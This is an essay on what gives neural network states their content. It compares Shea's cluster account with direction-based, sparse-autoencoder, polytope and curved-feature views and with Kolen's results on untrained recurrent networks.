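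Shea considers whether something other than a person's intentions could give the outputs their content. Jerry Fodor proposed that a state means "dog" if other things trigger it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. This may well be true of a network's "dog" output, but only because someone trained that output to go with dogs, so its content still depends on that person's intentions. Shea thinks natural selection could take over the trainer's role in animals. If the reward signals that drive an animal's learning have evolved purposes, those purposes could determine which responses are correct.

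We could also accept that interpreters supply some of the content. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan separates the mathematical content of a computational state from its cognitive content and gives them different roles in a theory. Renaming the outputs of the tank network doesn't change the mathematics, only what we say the network is doing for us. This makes the case less puzzling, but it means giving up the idea that the network itself determines everything its states are about.

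Disjunctive properties cause a different problem. Suppose all the samples in one cluster are red and all those in another are blue. If no training sample was yellow, then "red or yellow" is as common to the first cluster, and as distinctive of it, as "red" is. Shea discusses a similar case with longer lists of colours. He answers that the relevance clause admits only natural properties, roughly those that can figure in laws of nature, and that "red or yellow" is not one of them.

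To show what a natural property might be, Shea draws on Ruth Millikan's account of why some things support generalisations. If one cat likes fish, we can expect others to, because common ancestry keeps cats alike. Samples of a chemical element are alike because of their inner structure. No such link connects red things with yellow things. Shea adds that everyone who studies explanation needs some distinction of this kind, so the need is not peculiar to his theory.

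That is fair, but the appeal to laws of nature fits his own examples poorly. He counts verb phrases among the things clusters represent, and it is hard to think of a law of nature about them. He allows a weaker version, which only requires distinguishing predicates that suit causal or constitutive explanations from those that don't. This version can include verb phrases, but it makes the content depend on which explanations we find good, and a network may well group its inputs by a property for which we have no explanation yet.

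The rule also depends on the network's past, because it uses the training samples. If a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of the trained NETtalk, the new network would pronounce words just as well, but its clusters would have no content because it has no training samples. This is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that, in Shea's later view, Swampman has no settled content at first but acquires it as he interacts with the world and learns from the results.

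In the thesis, Shea says that one could loosen the tie to history, but that this would weaken the reason for attributing any content. One could, for instance, apply the rule to whatever inputs the accidental network now gets right. Training history fixes which inputs to use, but without it someone would have to choose them, and a different choice could give a different common property.

### Correlation, use and resemblance

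Fred Dretske began instead with lawful correlation, or natural information. In an example from *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), tree rings carry natural information about a tree's age. Hidden-layer clusters can carry it too. But natural information is very common and never false. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), a rock conveys information just as a thermometer does, and the natural response is that only the thermometer has the *function* of representing temperature.

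Defining content by correlation also leads back to disjunctions. In Landau and Keren's example, dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state means whatever it correlates with, it means "dog, or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse is no longer an error. Dretske did not equate information with representation, and in later work he tied content to what a state has the function of indicating.

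Millikan looks instead at the *consumer* of a sign, the part of the system that uses it. *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology* quotes her argument that the producer's job is to make signs that are "true *as the consumer reads the language*", and that anything else they may indicate is irrelevant. In a network, the consumers of a hidden layer are the layers after it. They respond to the vowel cluster by activating vowel outputs, which is correct only if the letter has a vowel sound, so Millikan's approach agrees with Shea's rule here.

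The approaches assign different contents to the cluster in the tank network. The later layers respond to the cluster by outputting "tank", which is correct only if there is a tank. On Millikan's approach, the cluster therefore plausibly means "tank" and is often false. If we go by correlation across both batches of photographs, it means "morning light" and is nearly always true. I see no reason to think that only one of these answers can be useful.

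 The first describes what the network is for, and the second predicts what it will do.

Shea's later work moves closer to Millikan. In *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) distinguish the information a signal carries from its functional content, which depends on the states of the world that keep senders and receivers using the signal. An alarm call might follow a harmless shadow nine times out of ten and an eagle once. If we go by frequency, the call mostly indicates shadows. But hiding helps only when there is an eagle, and this benefit keeps the animals calling and hiding. The functional content is therefore "eagle", and the other nine calls are false alarms.

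Shea's 2018 book, *Representation in Cognitive Science*, extends the idea to other systems. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) summarises the view as saying that a state represents a property when it carries information about that property that helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Training is a kind of learning, so it could supply a network's function, with less need for a person to interpret the outputs. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* stresses that Shea is now a pluralist who expects different kinds of content to be explanatory in different cases.

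Another kind is structural resemblance, the relation between a map and a city. O'Brien (1998), in *Connectionism, Analogicity and Mental Content*, argues that if the dynamics of neural networks govern thought, connectionists are committed to a resemblance theory of content. He and Jon Opie later developed this approach. In a colour classifier, for example, the cluster for orange might lie between those for red and yellow, as orange does in colour space. It would represent orange because of its place among the other clusters, not because of which samples activate it.

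Resemblance works when the relations between states matter to the task, but it may not settle what each state means. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave a language model sixty pairs of colour codes and colour names, then asked it to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the pairs were scrambled at random. When they rotated the whole colour space, so that every code had a different name but the relations between colours stayed the same, the model did about as well, at 36%. Yetman concludes that it had learned the structure of the space. But if the same structure fits two sets of names, something else must determine which point stands for orange.

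### Are clusters more than relays?

All these theories assume that there is some content to find. Haybron (2000), whom Shea cites, warned that a network's input–output behaviour doesn't show what its hidden layer is doing. He examined a difficulty for explaining networks by the information they store, though he didn't oppose such explanations. The same weights store everything a network has learned, so it is hard to say that one stored item, rather than the others, caused a particular output. Clusters make this a little easier, because they are groups of activation states and only some of them are active at a time. But one activation vector may carry information about a letter's sound, its spelling and its neighbours at once, and we can't tell which of these the network uses just from the fact that the vector affects the output.

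William Ramsey goes further in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). He argues that many supposed representations are relays, because they respond reliably to some condition and pass the effect on. A gun's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, and its movement causes the shot, but we gain nothing by saying that the pin represents the trigger. In a later paper, which Yetman quotes, Ramsey says researchers now treat any causal step between a network's input and output as a representation, which he calls "an utterly vacuous outlook".

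A coin sorter shows how the objection applies to Shea. Coins roll past a row of holes and drop through the first one that is large enough. A new coin lands in the same tube as earlier coins of its kind because it has the same diameter, and diameter is relevant to sorting coins by value. The sorter comes close to meeting the four conditions. If a metal washer lands among the pennies, we may even say the machine mistook it for a penny, but the washer's diameter explains everything that happened to it.

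Shea could reply that a coin's diameter explains where it goes but not why the machine is good at sorting money, which depends on coins of the same value having the same diameter. The reply is correct, but Ramsey can still reasonably ask why we should say that anything in the machine *represents* value, since we can state that fact about coins without saying so. A defender of clusters can either accept that coin sorters have very simple representations or require more than the four conditions.

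*Situated Neural Representations* defines a structural representation more strictly, as something that has the function of partly matching the structure of its target, being activated by signals from the target, guiding behaviour towards it, and operating even when no signals arrive. A map meets the last requirement because we can use it to plan a route before leaving home. Clusters in a simple feedforward classifier do not, because the hidden layer responds only to the current input. They may still be representations in Shea's sense, but they don't stand in for absent things, which Ramsey and many others want a representation to do.

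Yetman defends a less demanding standard for what counts as a representation. Imagine a translation program that groups English words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is new to the program, but it shares *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so the program puts it in the same group and translates it as *chaton*. Some critics think language models work in roughly this way, by approximate retrieval, and so don't use representations. Yetman replies that the groups plausibly represent features of the input. The groups are very similar to clusters, so if he is right, Shea's types are safe from this objection. Ramsey, though, would probably take the example to show how little is now required for something to be called a representation.

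### Testing for content in language models

Shea's argument begins with success on new inputs, which is easy to find in language models. Yetman describes Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained in 2023 on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When they left a quarter of the game tree out of the training data, the model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games. Yetman takes this as strong evidence that the model does not rely on a look-up table, but he warns that such results do not by themselves prove that a system uses representations. Proving that requires intervening on the system's internal states.

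Harding proposes three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property: the pattern carries *information* about the property, the system *uses* that information to perform its task, and the pattern can *misrepresent* the property. Testing each criterion requires a different experiment.

For information, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read the property from the activation vectors, and test it on inputs it was not trained on. The quantity of interest is the mutual information between the property Z and the activations h:

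I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half of all letters have vowel sounds, H(Z) is 1 bit. The probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so an error of 0.2 bits means the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a letter has a vowel sound.

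A probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the information the probe detects. To test whether the network uses it, researchers change an activation vector so that probes become less certain about the property, while the answers of probes for other properties barely change. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% and "are" at 1%. If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model switches to "was" at 99%, the intervention has disturbed something else.

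To test for misrepresentation, one starts with a mistake by the model. Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from Google, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it treats "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the suspicion was right. One could run the same experiment on the *y* in "yacht", moving its activation vector from the vowel cluster towards the consonants and checking whether NETtalk then produces the right sound. This would directly test what Shea infers from the network's success.

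The main difficulty is intervening on one property without affecting others. Researchers can't train probes for every other property, so they have to test only the most likely alternatives. Harding suggests comparing the results with those of random changes of the same size, and using inputs that have one of two related properties but not the other. For the tank network, these would be photographs of tanks in the afternoon. Where properties can't be separated, she allows that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

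Researchers have begun to apply these ideas. Williams and colleagues describe early studies that used probes to read from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and presented this as the model's "belief". The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly, and that a belief must also drive behaviour. In 2024, Marks and Tegmark responded with new datasets and with interventions to test whether those states affected the model's outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt Harding's three criteria for when activations count as representations.

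Yetman keeps the requirements of information and use but drops misrepresentation. He imagines a map of Toronto that is right about the highways and wrong about everything else. A driver who stays on the highways does as well with it as with a perfect map, so a representation can be wrong without causing failure. This is compatible with Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the map does misrepresent the side streets. But her test would miss this error, because correcting the side streets would not improve the driver's performance.

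Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto explains how someone gets from the station to any other place, so he thinks we should ask whether a state supports robust behaviour concerning the property in general. That seems right for maps, but with language models it is hard to say what counts as an error without specifying a task. If a model completes "Lightning never strikes the same place" with "twice", the resulting sentence is false but the prediction is good. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum post, argues that a model in this position is not misrepresenting anything "by its own lights", because it predicts the next word well.

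Theories based on function give an answer that depends on which function they choose. The state that leads to "twice" may be accurate if the task is to predict text, but in error if later training has rewarded the model for true answers. Harding points out that language models go through several stages of training with different objectives, and she avoids the problem by stipulating the task. Landau and Keren likewise recommend asking what activations do for a model in particular tasks, since correlations and similarities between models don't determine what the activations mean. As with the tank detector, we can't say whether a language model's hidden state is mistaken until we have said what it is supposed to help the model do.

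## Are clusters the right unit, or are directions, regions or learned features better?

Most researchers who look for content in language models today look for directions, and they seldom begin with clusters. A *feature direction* is a direction in a layer's state space along which activations vary with some property of the input. Researchers read the property by measuring how far an activation vector lies in that direction, and they change it by moving the vector along the direction.

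The *linear representation hypothesis* makes directions the general unit of representation. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022). They count 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Barez and colleagues write the strong form of the hypothesis as a sum:

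h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here h is the activation vector, each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the current input. The directions are the same for every input, but the strengths vary. Multiplying each entry of h by the matching entry of φ and adding the results gives an estimate of the concept's strength.

In a layer with two units whose activations can be negative, "animal" could have the direction (0.8, 0.6) and "plural" the direction (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are at right angles, so changing the strength of one feature does not affect the measured strength of the other.

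| Word | Animal strength | Plural strength | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | 3 | 0 | (2.4, 1.8) |
| mice | 3 | 1 | (1.8, 2.6) |
| table | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| tables | 0 | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| sponge | 1.5 | 0 | (1.2, 0.9) |

For "mice", the animal reading is 0.8 × 1.8 + 0.6 × 2.6 = 3, which is correct. On this view, two activation vectors share a type to the extent that both are strong in the same direction, and one vector can belong to many types at once.

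If we leave out "sponge" for now, the clusters and the animal direction agree. "Mouse" and "mice" are 1 apart, as are "table" and "tables", and the two pairs are at least 3 apart. But the plural direction groups "mice" with "tables". Hierarchical clustering merges "mice" with "mouse" before it reaches "tables", so no cut of the tree groups the plurals without their singulars.

"Sponge" is 1.5 from both "mouse" and "table", so it is a borderline case if we sort words into clusters. But its value along the animal direction is half that of "mouse", which seems a fair description of a word that can mean a sea creature or a dishwashing tool.

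Directions also explain some successes that clusters can't. Suppose "tables" was not in the training set. The plural direction explains why the network gives it a plural verb, because the next layer can read the plural strength of "tables" just as it reads that of "mice". Its position near "table", in the cluster for things that aren't animals, doesn't explain this. Ten independent yes-or-no properties can combine in 1,024 ways, so a network could need 1,024 clusters to represent them, but only ten directions.

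### How far the linear hypothesis holds

Under the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, models represent *all* their features as directions, while the weak version requires this of only some features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for current language models. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in a counterexample. They recommend that every claim specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data. It should also specify whether the model uses the feature or whether the feature can merely be read from the activations. This is close to Harding's distinction between information and use.

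A linear probe can fail because it tests for the wrong content, even when the network represents related content as a direction. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on Othello-GPT. According to Lee and colleagues, probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against directions. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

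Other relations are not linear, even though models can recall them. A 2025 study by Merullo and colleagues found linear relations for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that a plain sum of vectors also loses order, since adding the vectors for 2, 1 and 7 gives the same result as adding those for 2, 7 and 1.

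The mathematical arguments that training favours directions apply to a model's last layer, but in experiments the clearest directions usually appear in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this gap between theory and experiment as an open problem.

### More features than units

A layer with *n* units can have at most *n* directions that are all at right angles to one another, but language models seem to distinguish far more properties than they have units in a layer. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, they do this by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, which causes some interference between features.

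We can fit three features into two units by spacing their directions evenly around a circle: P = (1, 0), Q = (−0.5, 0.87) and R = (−0.5, −0.87).

- If only P is present, the layer is at (1, 0), and the readings for P, Q and R are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the next layer sets negative values to zero, these become 1, 0 and 0, which is right.
- If P and Q are both present, the layer is at (0.5, 0.87). The readings become 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which picks out the right features at half their strength.
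- If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the layer is at (0, 0), exactly as if none were.

The scheme works as long as few features are present at once. Language plausibly meets this condition, because any given topic, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, is absent from most passages. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated the effect in small networks trained on artificial data. Each feature was rarely present in the data, and a nonlinear function in the networks filtered out the interference.

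*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store can grow exponentially with its number of units, even if a linear readout has to recover each feature. But a next layer with 1,000 units computes only 1,000 weighted sums, so it can't read out each of a million features separately. A feature can therefore be readable in principle without making a separate difference to what happens next, which matters if we want features to be vehicles.

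Superposition would explain why single units often respond to unrelated things, such as lipstick and wild boars. In the example, the first unit takes part in all three features. But Barez and colleagues caution that units with several meanings don't prove superposition, because they can also arise when a layer has enough units for all its features.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If the directions are not the units' own axes, researchers have to find them some other way. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network trained to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few items from a long learned list, called a dictionary. It has two parts:

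- The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of strengths, z = ReLU(Wh + b). W and b are learned weights and offsets, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.
- The decoder rebuilds the vector as ĥ = Dz. Each column of D is one dictionary item, a direction in the model's state space, and the decoder adds these up in the strengths given by z.

The dictionary is usually several times longer than the activation vector. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following loss small on average over a large body of text:

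loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The second penalises the total strength of the active items, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Counting the active items would be more direct, but a small change in a strength usually leaves the count the same, so training would get no signal about how to lower it. Researchers fix the length of each dictionary item at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the items very long.

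Suppose the dictionary contains P, Q and R, and the vector is (0.9, 0.1). Using P alone at 0.9 rebuilds the vector with a squared error of 0.01. Using P at 0.96 and Q at 0.12 rebuilds it exactly, apart from rounding. If λ is 0.2, the losses are 0.19 and 0.21, so P alone is better. If λ is 0.01, the losses are 0.019 and 0.011, so P and Q together are better. Whether the state contains the feature Q therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

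A larger dictionary often splits a feature into several narrower ones, and Williams and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. The same question arises about where to cut a tree of clusters. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) stress in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a good reconstruction does not show that the dictionary is the only one possible. A second training run may produce a different one.

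If learned features are the unit, two activation vectors are of the same type when the same dictionary item is active in both. The ReLU gives an absent item a strength of exactly zero, so the line between absent and present is sharp. A present item can be weak or strong, whereas a state at the edge of a cluster is as much a member as one at its centre. A feature's strength can also affect the output. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased its strength, the model's answers turned towards the bridge.

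Sparse autoencoders are best at producing an inventory of candidate features, including ones that researchers had not thought of and so could not have probed for. Researchers then have to test what role each candidate plays in the model's processing.

### When the choice of axes matters

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky pointed out that in a purely linear network, the difference between local and distributed representation depends on how we choose the axes. Suppose a layer of two units has activations (1, 1) for vowels and (1, −1) for consonants. The representation is distributed, because each pattern involves both units. If we instead describe the same states by half the sum and half the difference of the two activations, vowels become (1, 0) and consonants (0, 1), and the representation looks local.

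If a unit in the next layer had weights of 3 and 1 on the old axes, its weights on the new axes are 4 and 2. It receives 4 for vowels and 2 for consonants under either description, so no behaviour of the network could show that one description is right.

This changes if the layer sets negative activations to zero. With the original axes, the consonant pattern (1, −1) becomes (1, 0), and the next unit receives 3. With the new axes, the pattern (0, 1) has no negative values, so the next unit still receives 2. The choice of axes therefore changes what the network computes, but only where the processing is nonlinear.

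Language models contain both kinds of place. Some layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit. Between them runs the *residual stream*, a running total to which each part of the model adds its output. Barez and colleagues explain that no operation in the residual stream singles out the units' axes, so it makes little sense to ask what one of its units represents, though a direction or a whole pattern may still represent something.

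### Regions where the processing stays linear

If the choice of representational unit matters because of nonlinear processing, we could use that processing to draw the boundaries between representations. In the earlier example, a network unit output 1 for A, at (0.9, 0.1), and 0 for B, at (0.8, 0.2), so this approach would separate the two vectors even though they belonged to one cluster.

The unit outputs 10 × H1 − 10 × H2 − 7 where H1 − H2 is greater than 0.7, and 0 everywhere else. The line H1 − H2 = 0.7 is therefore a boundary between two rules, each linear apart from the constant. Every such unit in the later layers adds a boundary, and together the boundaries divide the state space into flat-sided regions called *polytopes*. Within a polytope, the rest of the network applies a single rule of this kind.

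Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed describing networks in these terms in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*. They gave each polytope a code, with a 1 for every later unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. In the strictest sense, two activation vectors are of the same type if they have the same code. A and B have different codes, although they are in the same cluster. Two clusters can also share one polytope. This happens if the only later unit has weights of 1 and 1, because it is then on for A, B and the two vectors in the other cluster.

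Black and colleagues proposed polytopes partly because of a problem with directions. In a purely linear network without constants, doubling an activation vector doubles every output, so the top answer stays the same. But when they scaled up the hidden activations that an image classifier produced for a cougar, its answer changed to "cheetah", even though the direction of the activations was the same. The linear hypothesis doesn't specify the range in which a direction keeps its meaning, but polytopes might.

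Single polytopes are too small to be useful types, because their number grows exponentially with the number of units. *On polytopes*, a forum post, argues that listing all of a network's polytopes is not feasible. Black and colleagues therefore took the basic unit of meaning to be a *group* of nearby polytopes with similar rules, and measured the distance between polytopes by counting the later units that are on for one and off for the other. These groups are clusters, with distance based on later processing. The approach is similar to Shea's processing topography analysis, although it records which later units switch on and not how much the outputs change.

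Black and colleagues tested the idea by clustering activation vectors from an image classifier and from GPT-2. Most clusters had a single recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the codes also produced meaningful groups. But when they extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, most of those also had a single meaning, so the experiment did not favour regions over directions.

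Black and colleagues also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The boundaries were denser, but only slightly. They further predicted that scaling a vector would change the network's answer where the vector crossed many boundaries. This was only partly right, because many answers changed where boundaries were sparse. They were unsure whether the gain was worth the extra complexity.

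A comment in the online discussion of the polytope lens calls clustering a "non-decompositional approach". Clustering identifies what a whole state means but doesn't divide the state into parts. In our example, a cluster containing only "mice" would show that the state stands for mice, but not that it shares one part with "mouse" and another with "tables".

### Azhar's polytopes

The philosopher Feraz Azhar had already proposed polytopes as the vehicles of content in 2016, but, as Townsend explains, he placed their boundaries where the network's answer changes. If an output unit computes 2 × H1 + 3 × H2 + 0.3 and answers "vowel" for one sign and "consonant" for the other, the boundary is the line where this sum is zero. Two activation vectors are of the same type if they lead to the same answer.

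Azhar assigns each region a content by measuring how much it is associated with each class of input. For class x and region y, the quantity is

p(x, y) × log₂[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

Suppose that, of five vowels and five consonants, one consonant falls on the wrong side, so the first region contains all the vowels and one consonant. The region's value is 0.5 × log₂(0.5 / 0.3), or 0.37, for vowels and 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.3), or −0.16, for consonants. Its content is therefore "vowel", and the stray consonant is an error. This calculation gives exact results, whereas Shea's rule needs an unspecified limit on exceptions.

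Azhar's regions also have exact edges, so a vector halfway between two clusters is no longer a problem. But in a network with one hidden layer, the regions repeat the output and leave out any broader or narrower categories, which is also the drawback of measuring distance by its effects. Much of a region may also be empty. Clusters show where the states fall, which is more informative if we want to know how the network sorted its inputs before producing an output.

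### Circles and other curved features

Some contents have a structure that neither a single direction nor a set of separate kinds captures. According to Lee and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange both the days of the week and the months in circles.

If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, each is 51.4 degrees from the next. Adding two days means turning by 102.9 degrees, whichever day we start from, and going past Sunday leads back to Monday. Along the direction that points to Monday, Monday has a reading of 1, and Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62. A threshold above 0.62 would identify Monday, but we shouldn't treat the reading as a strength, because Tuesday is not 62% Monday. Seven clusters would identify the days but leave out their order. Here, two vectors are of the same type if they have the same angle, and representing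 the angle takes two dimensions.

Finding a circle does not prove that it is the basic unit. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that ordered circles can also emerge when a network compresses and rebuilds features that each have a single direction. The paper distinguishes two meanings of "linear". One is that every feature has a single direction, and the other is that features combine by addition and scaling. A circle can fail the first and still meet the second, because a point on it can be one term in a sum.

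*How to track your tangent space* (2026) describes activations in this more general way, as sums of one point from each of several shapes, only some of which are straight. The vector for a word might combine a point on the line for "animal" with a point on the circle of days. Joshi and colleagues allow for such cases by defining a feature as a subspace, which can be a line, a plane or something larger. They leave the question of whether a subspace means anything to further evidence.

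Curved representations also occur outside the calendar examples. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that language models such as Llama-3.2 represent the mean and spread of a distribution along curved surfaces. On such a surface, the best direction for reading a value can change with the value, so a probe that works for small means may fail for large ones. The paper also mentions a proposal to treat concepts as convex regions and states as sums of points from those regions.

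Lee and colleagues list an exception that is not a curve. A 2025 study by Walker and colleagues found "centroid affinity" representations of handwritten digits in an image model. As the name suggests, these depend on closeness to a central point. Clusters are well suited to this sort of case.

### Comparing the units on colour networks

Townsend compared Shea's clusters and Azhar's polytopes with the structural resemblance view that O'Brien and Opie defend. On that view, the vehicles are individual activation vectors, so two vectors in one cluster can differ slightly in content.

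He trained 660 networks, each with one hidden layer of 2 to 25 units. The inputs were measurements of the light reflected by colour chips, at 61 wavelengths in one data set and 421 in the other. Some networks learned to name the hue, some the lightness and some the saturation. The networks were right on more than 98% of samples for hue and lightness, and on about 90% for saturation.

Townsend then measured the distances between activation vectors in each network and correlated them with the corresponding distances in other networks. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match. He also compared the category averages with the Munsell system, a standard description of how people judge colours, in which the hues form a circle.

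| What he compared | Average correlations |
|---|---|
| All activation vectors, same task | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Category averages, same task | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Vectors within one category, same task | 0.48 to 0.81 |
| All activation vectors, different tasks | 0.07 to 0.57 |
| Category averages and the Munsell system | 0.89 to 0.97 |

Networks that learned the same task arranged the colours in similar ways, and the arrangement matched human judgements, although training had only required them to tell the categories apart. Townsend concludes that structural resemblance explains these networks more fully than clusters or polytopes, which ignore relations between groups. He also found that the vectors tend to gather near the corners and edges of the state space, and that there is not always a clear gap between neighbouring groups.

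The results reveal something that a list of clusters leaves out, but they do not directly test the three units against each other, because measuring distances can't show which differences the network uses. Townsend describes the relations between colours as information the networks do not exploit. By Harding's standard, that would count against saying the networks represent these relations. The match with human judgements may also come partly from the light itself, since the category averages in the input layer already correlated at 0.76 to 0.88 with those in the hidden layer.

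Townsend also objects, crediting Opie, that a network transforms particular activation vectors, not clusters or regions. If content is supposed to help cause behaviour, a region seems the wrong thing to carry it. He suggests the natural reply that every vector in the region is a vehicle and that they all have the same content. This is already part of Shea's radical version, in which the vectors in a cluster are tokens of one type.

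### Which unit for which job

These units can describe the same network at the same time, and each is best at explaining something different:

| Unit | Two activation vectors are of the same type if | Best at explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | they lie close together and apart from the rest | why new examples of a familiar kind get the right answer |
| Direction | both are strong in that direction | new combinations of familiar properties, and differences of degree |
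| Learned feature | the same dictionary item is active in both | which properties a state may contain, when nobody knows what to look for |
| Polytope | the same later units are on | where the network's rule changes |
| Curved feature | they are at the same place on the curve | reasoning about order and cycles |

Shea could accept most of this, since he already counts principal components, which are directions, as vehicles in some networks. But he would have to give up the idea that clusters are the general answer. A network that handles "tables" correctly by combining two properties is not sorting its inputs into one set of kinds, and finer levels of clusters do not change that.

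An experiment could help decide which unit best describes a particular feature. One could move the vector for "table" in small steps towards "mouse" and observe the output. If the output changes in proportion, the network is using a direction. If the output stays the same for most of the way and then switches abruptly, the network distinguishes two kinds, and a cluster or region describes each one better. For the days of the week, one could move from Monday to Thursday in a straight line or around the circle. If the model uses the circle, only the second route should pass through Tuesday and Wednesday.

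## Does training create the clusters, or would any network show them?

All the clusters described so far came from trained networks, so training may have created them. *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) examines what happens without training. It uses the Reber grammar, the same artificial grammar whose states matched the clusters in Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' trained recurrent network. The grammar has five states, and each letter of a string moves it from one to another.

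Kolen built a network of the same kind with two hidden units and left it untrained, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. He fed it the grammar's strings of up to eight letters and recorded the hidden state at the end of each. The states formed tight clumps. Hierarchical clustering grouped the strings by their last letter, and within those groups by the letter before it. A second type of recurrent network, in which each letter has its own full set of weights, gave a similar result.

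### Why an untrained network has clusters

In a recurrent network, each letter acts as a map from the current hidden state to the next one. If the map shrinks the space, it brings any two states closer together, whatever they were. Kolen illustrates this with three maps that halve all distances. Here the letters a, b and c stand for them:

- a takes (x, y) to (0.5x, 0.5y + 0.5)
- b takes (x, y) to (0.5x, 0.5y)
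- c takes (x, y) to (0.5x + 0.5, 0.5y)

We can start from opposite corners of the space and read the same letters:

| Letters read | From (0, 0) | From (1, 1) | Distance apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.41 |
| a | (0, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.71 |
| a, then b | (0, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.35 |

The shrinking alone creates the clusters. Every string that ends in "b" finishes in the bottom left quarter of the square, with those that end in "ab" in the top left part of that quarter and those that end in "cb" in the bottom right part.

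Kolen's random weights have much the same effect. Working through his published numbers shows that the letter T sends every possible state into a region about 0.16 wide and 0.15 high, while V sends them all into a region of about the same size, well to the right of the first.

The clusters match the grammar because a string's last two letters nearly always determine its grammatical state. For example, a string that ends in TX is in state 3, and one that ends in XX is in state 2. Kolen's tree shows one exception, strings that end in PV, which can be in state 4 or state 5. A network that sorts strings by their last two letters therefore almost sorts them by grammatical state, without learning anything about the grammar.

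The untrained network separates the grammar's states, though it doesn't bring each state's strings together. For example, strings that end in BT, TS and SS are all in state 1, but those ending in BT sit with the other strings that end in T, away from those ending in TS and SS.

Other grammars would be harder for an untrained network. If the last letter of a string had to repeat the first, with ten letters in between, the halving maps would shrink the difference due to the first letter by a factor of 1,024 before the last letter. An untrained network would in practice have lost that difference, so clusters for the first letter would have to come from training.

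Kolen concludes that the most cited discovery about training a recurrent network is "a property independent of its training". On his account, training mainly adjusts how the output layer reads the hidden state. The hidden layer still has something to learn, because networks usually start with small weights, which shrink the state space so much that the regions for different letters overlap. He infers that much of the training time goes into separating these regions.

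Kolen's argument concerns recurrent networks, and he allows that cluster analysis may be justified for feedforward ones because of their properties. A feedforward network like NETtalk processes each input once, so its activations cannot cluster by a history of earlier inputs. But Elman's word-prediction network is recurrent, so Kolen's mechanism supports Plate's worry that the network's average activations for different nouns could be similar without any learning.

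### What remains of the claim about learning

Shea holds that a network with random weights has no vehicles, and that they develop only through training. He considers this an important advantage. The designer of a classical computer has to supply its basic symbols at the start, and the computer can then learn only by combining them. Shea thinks that taking the basic symbols for granted pushes Jerry Fodor towards the implausible view that our basic concepts are innate. A network that forms new clusters would show how a system could acquire new basic representations.

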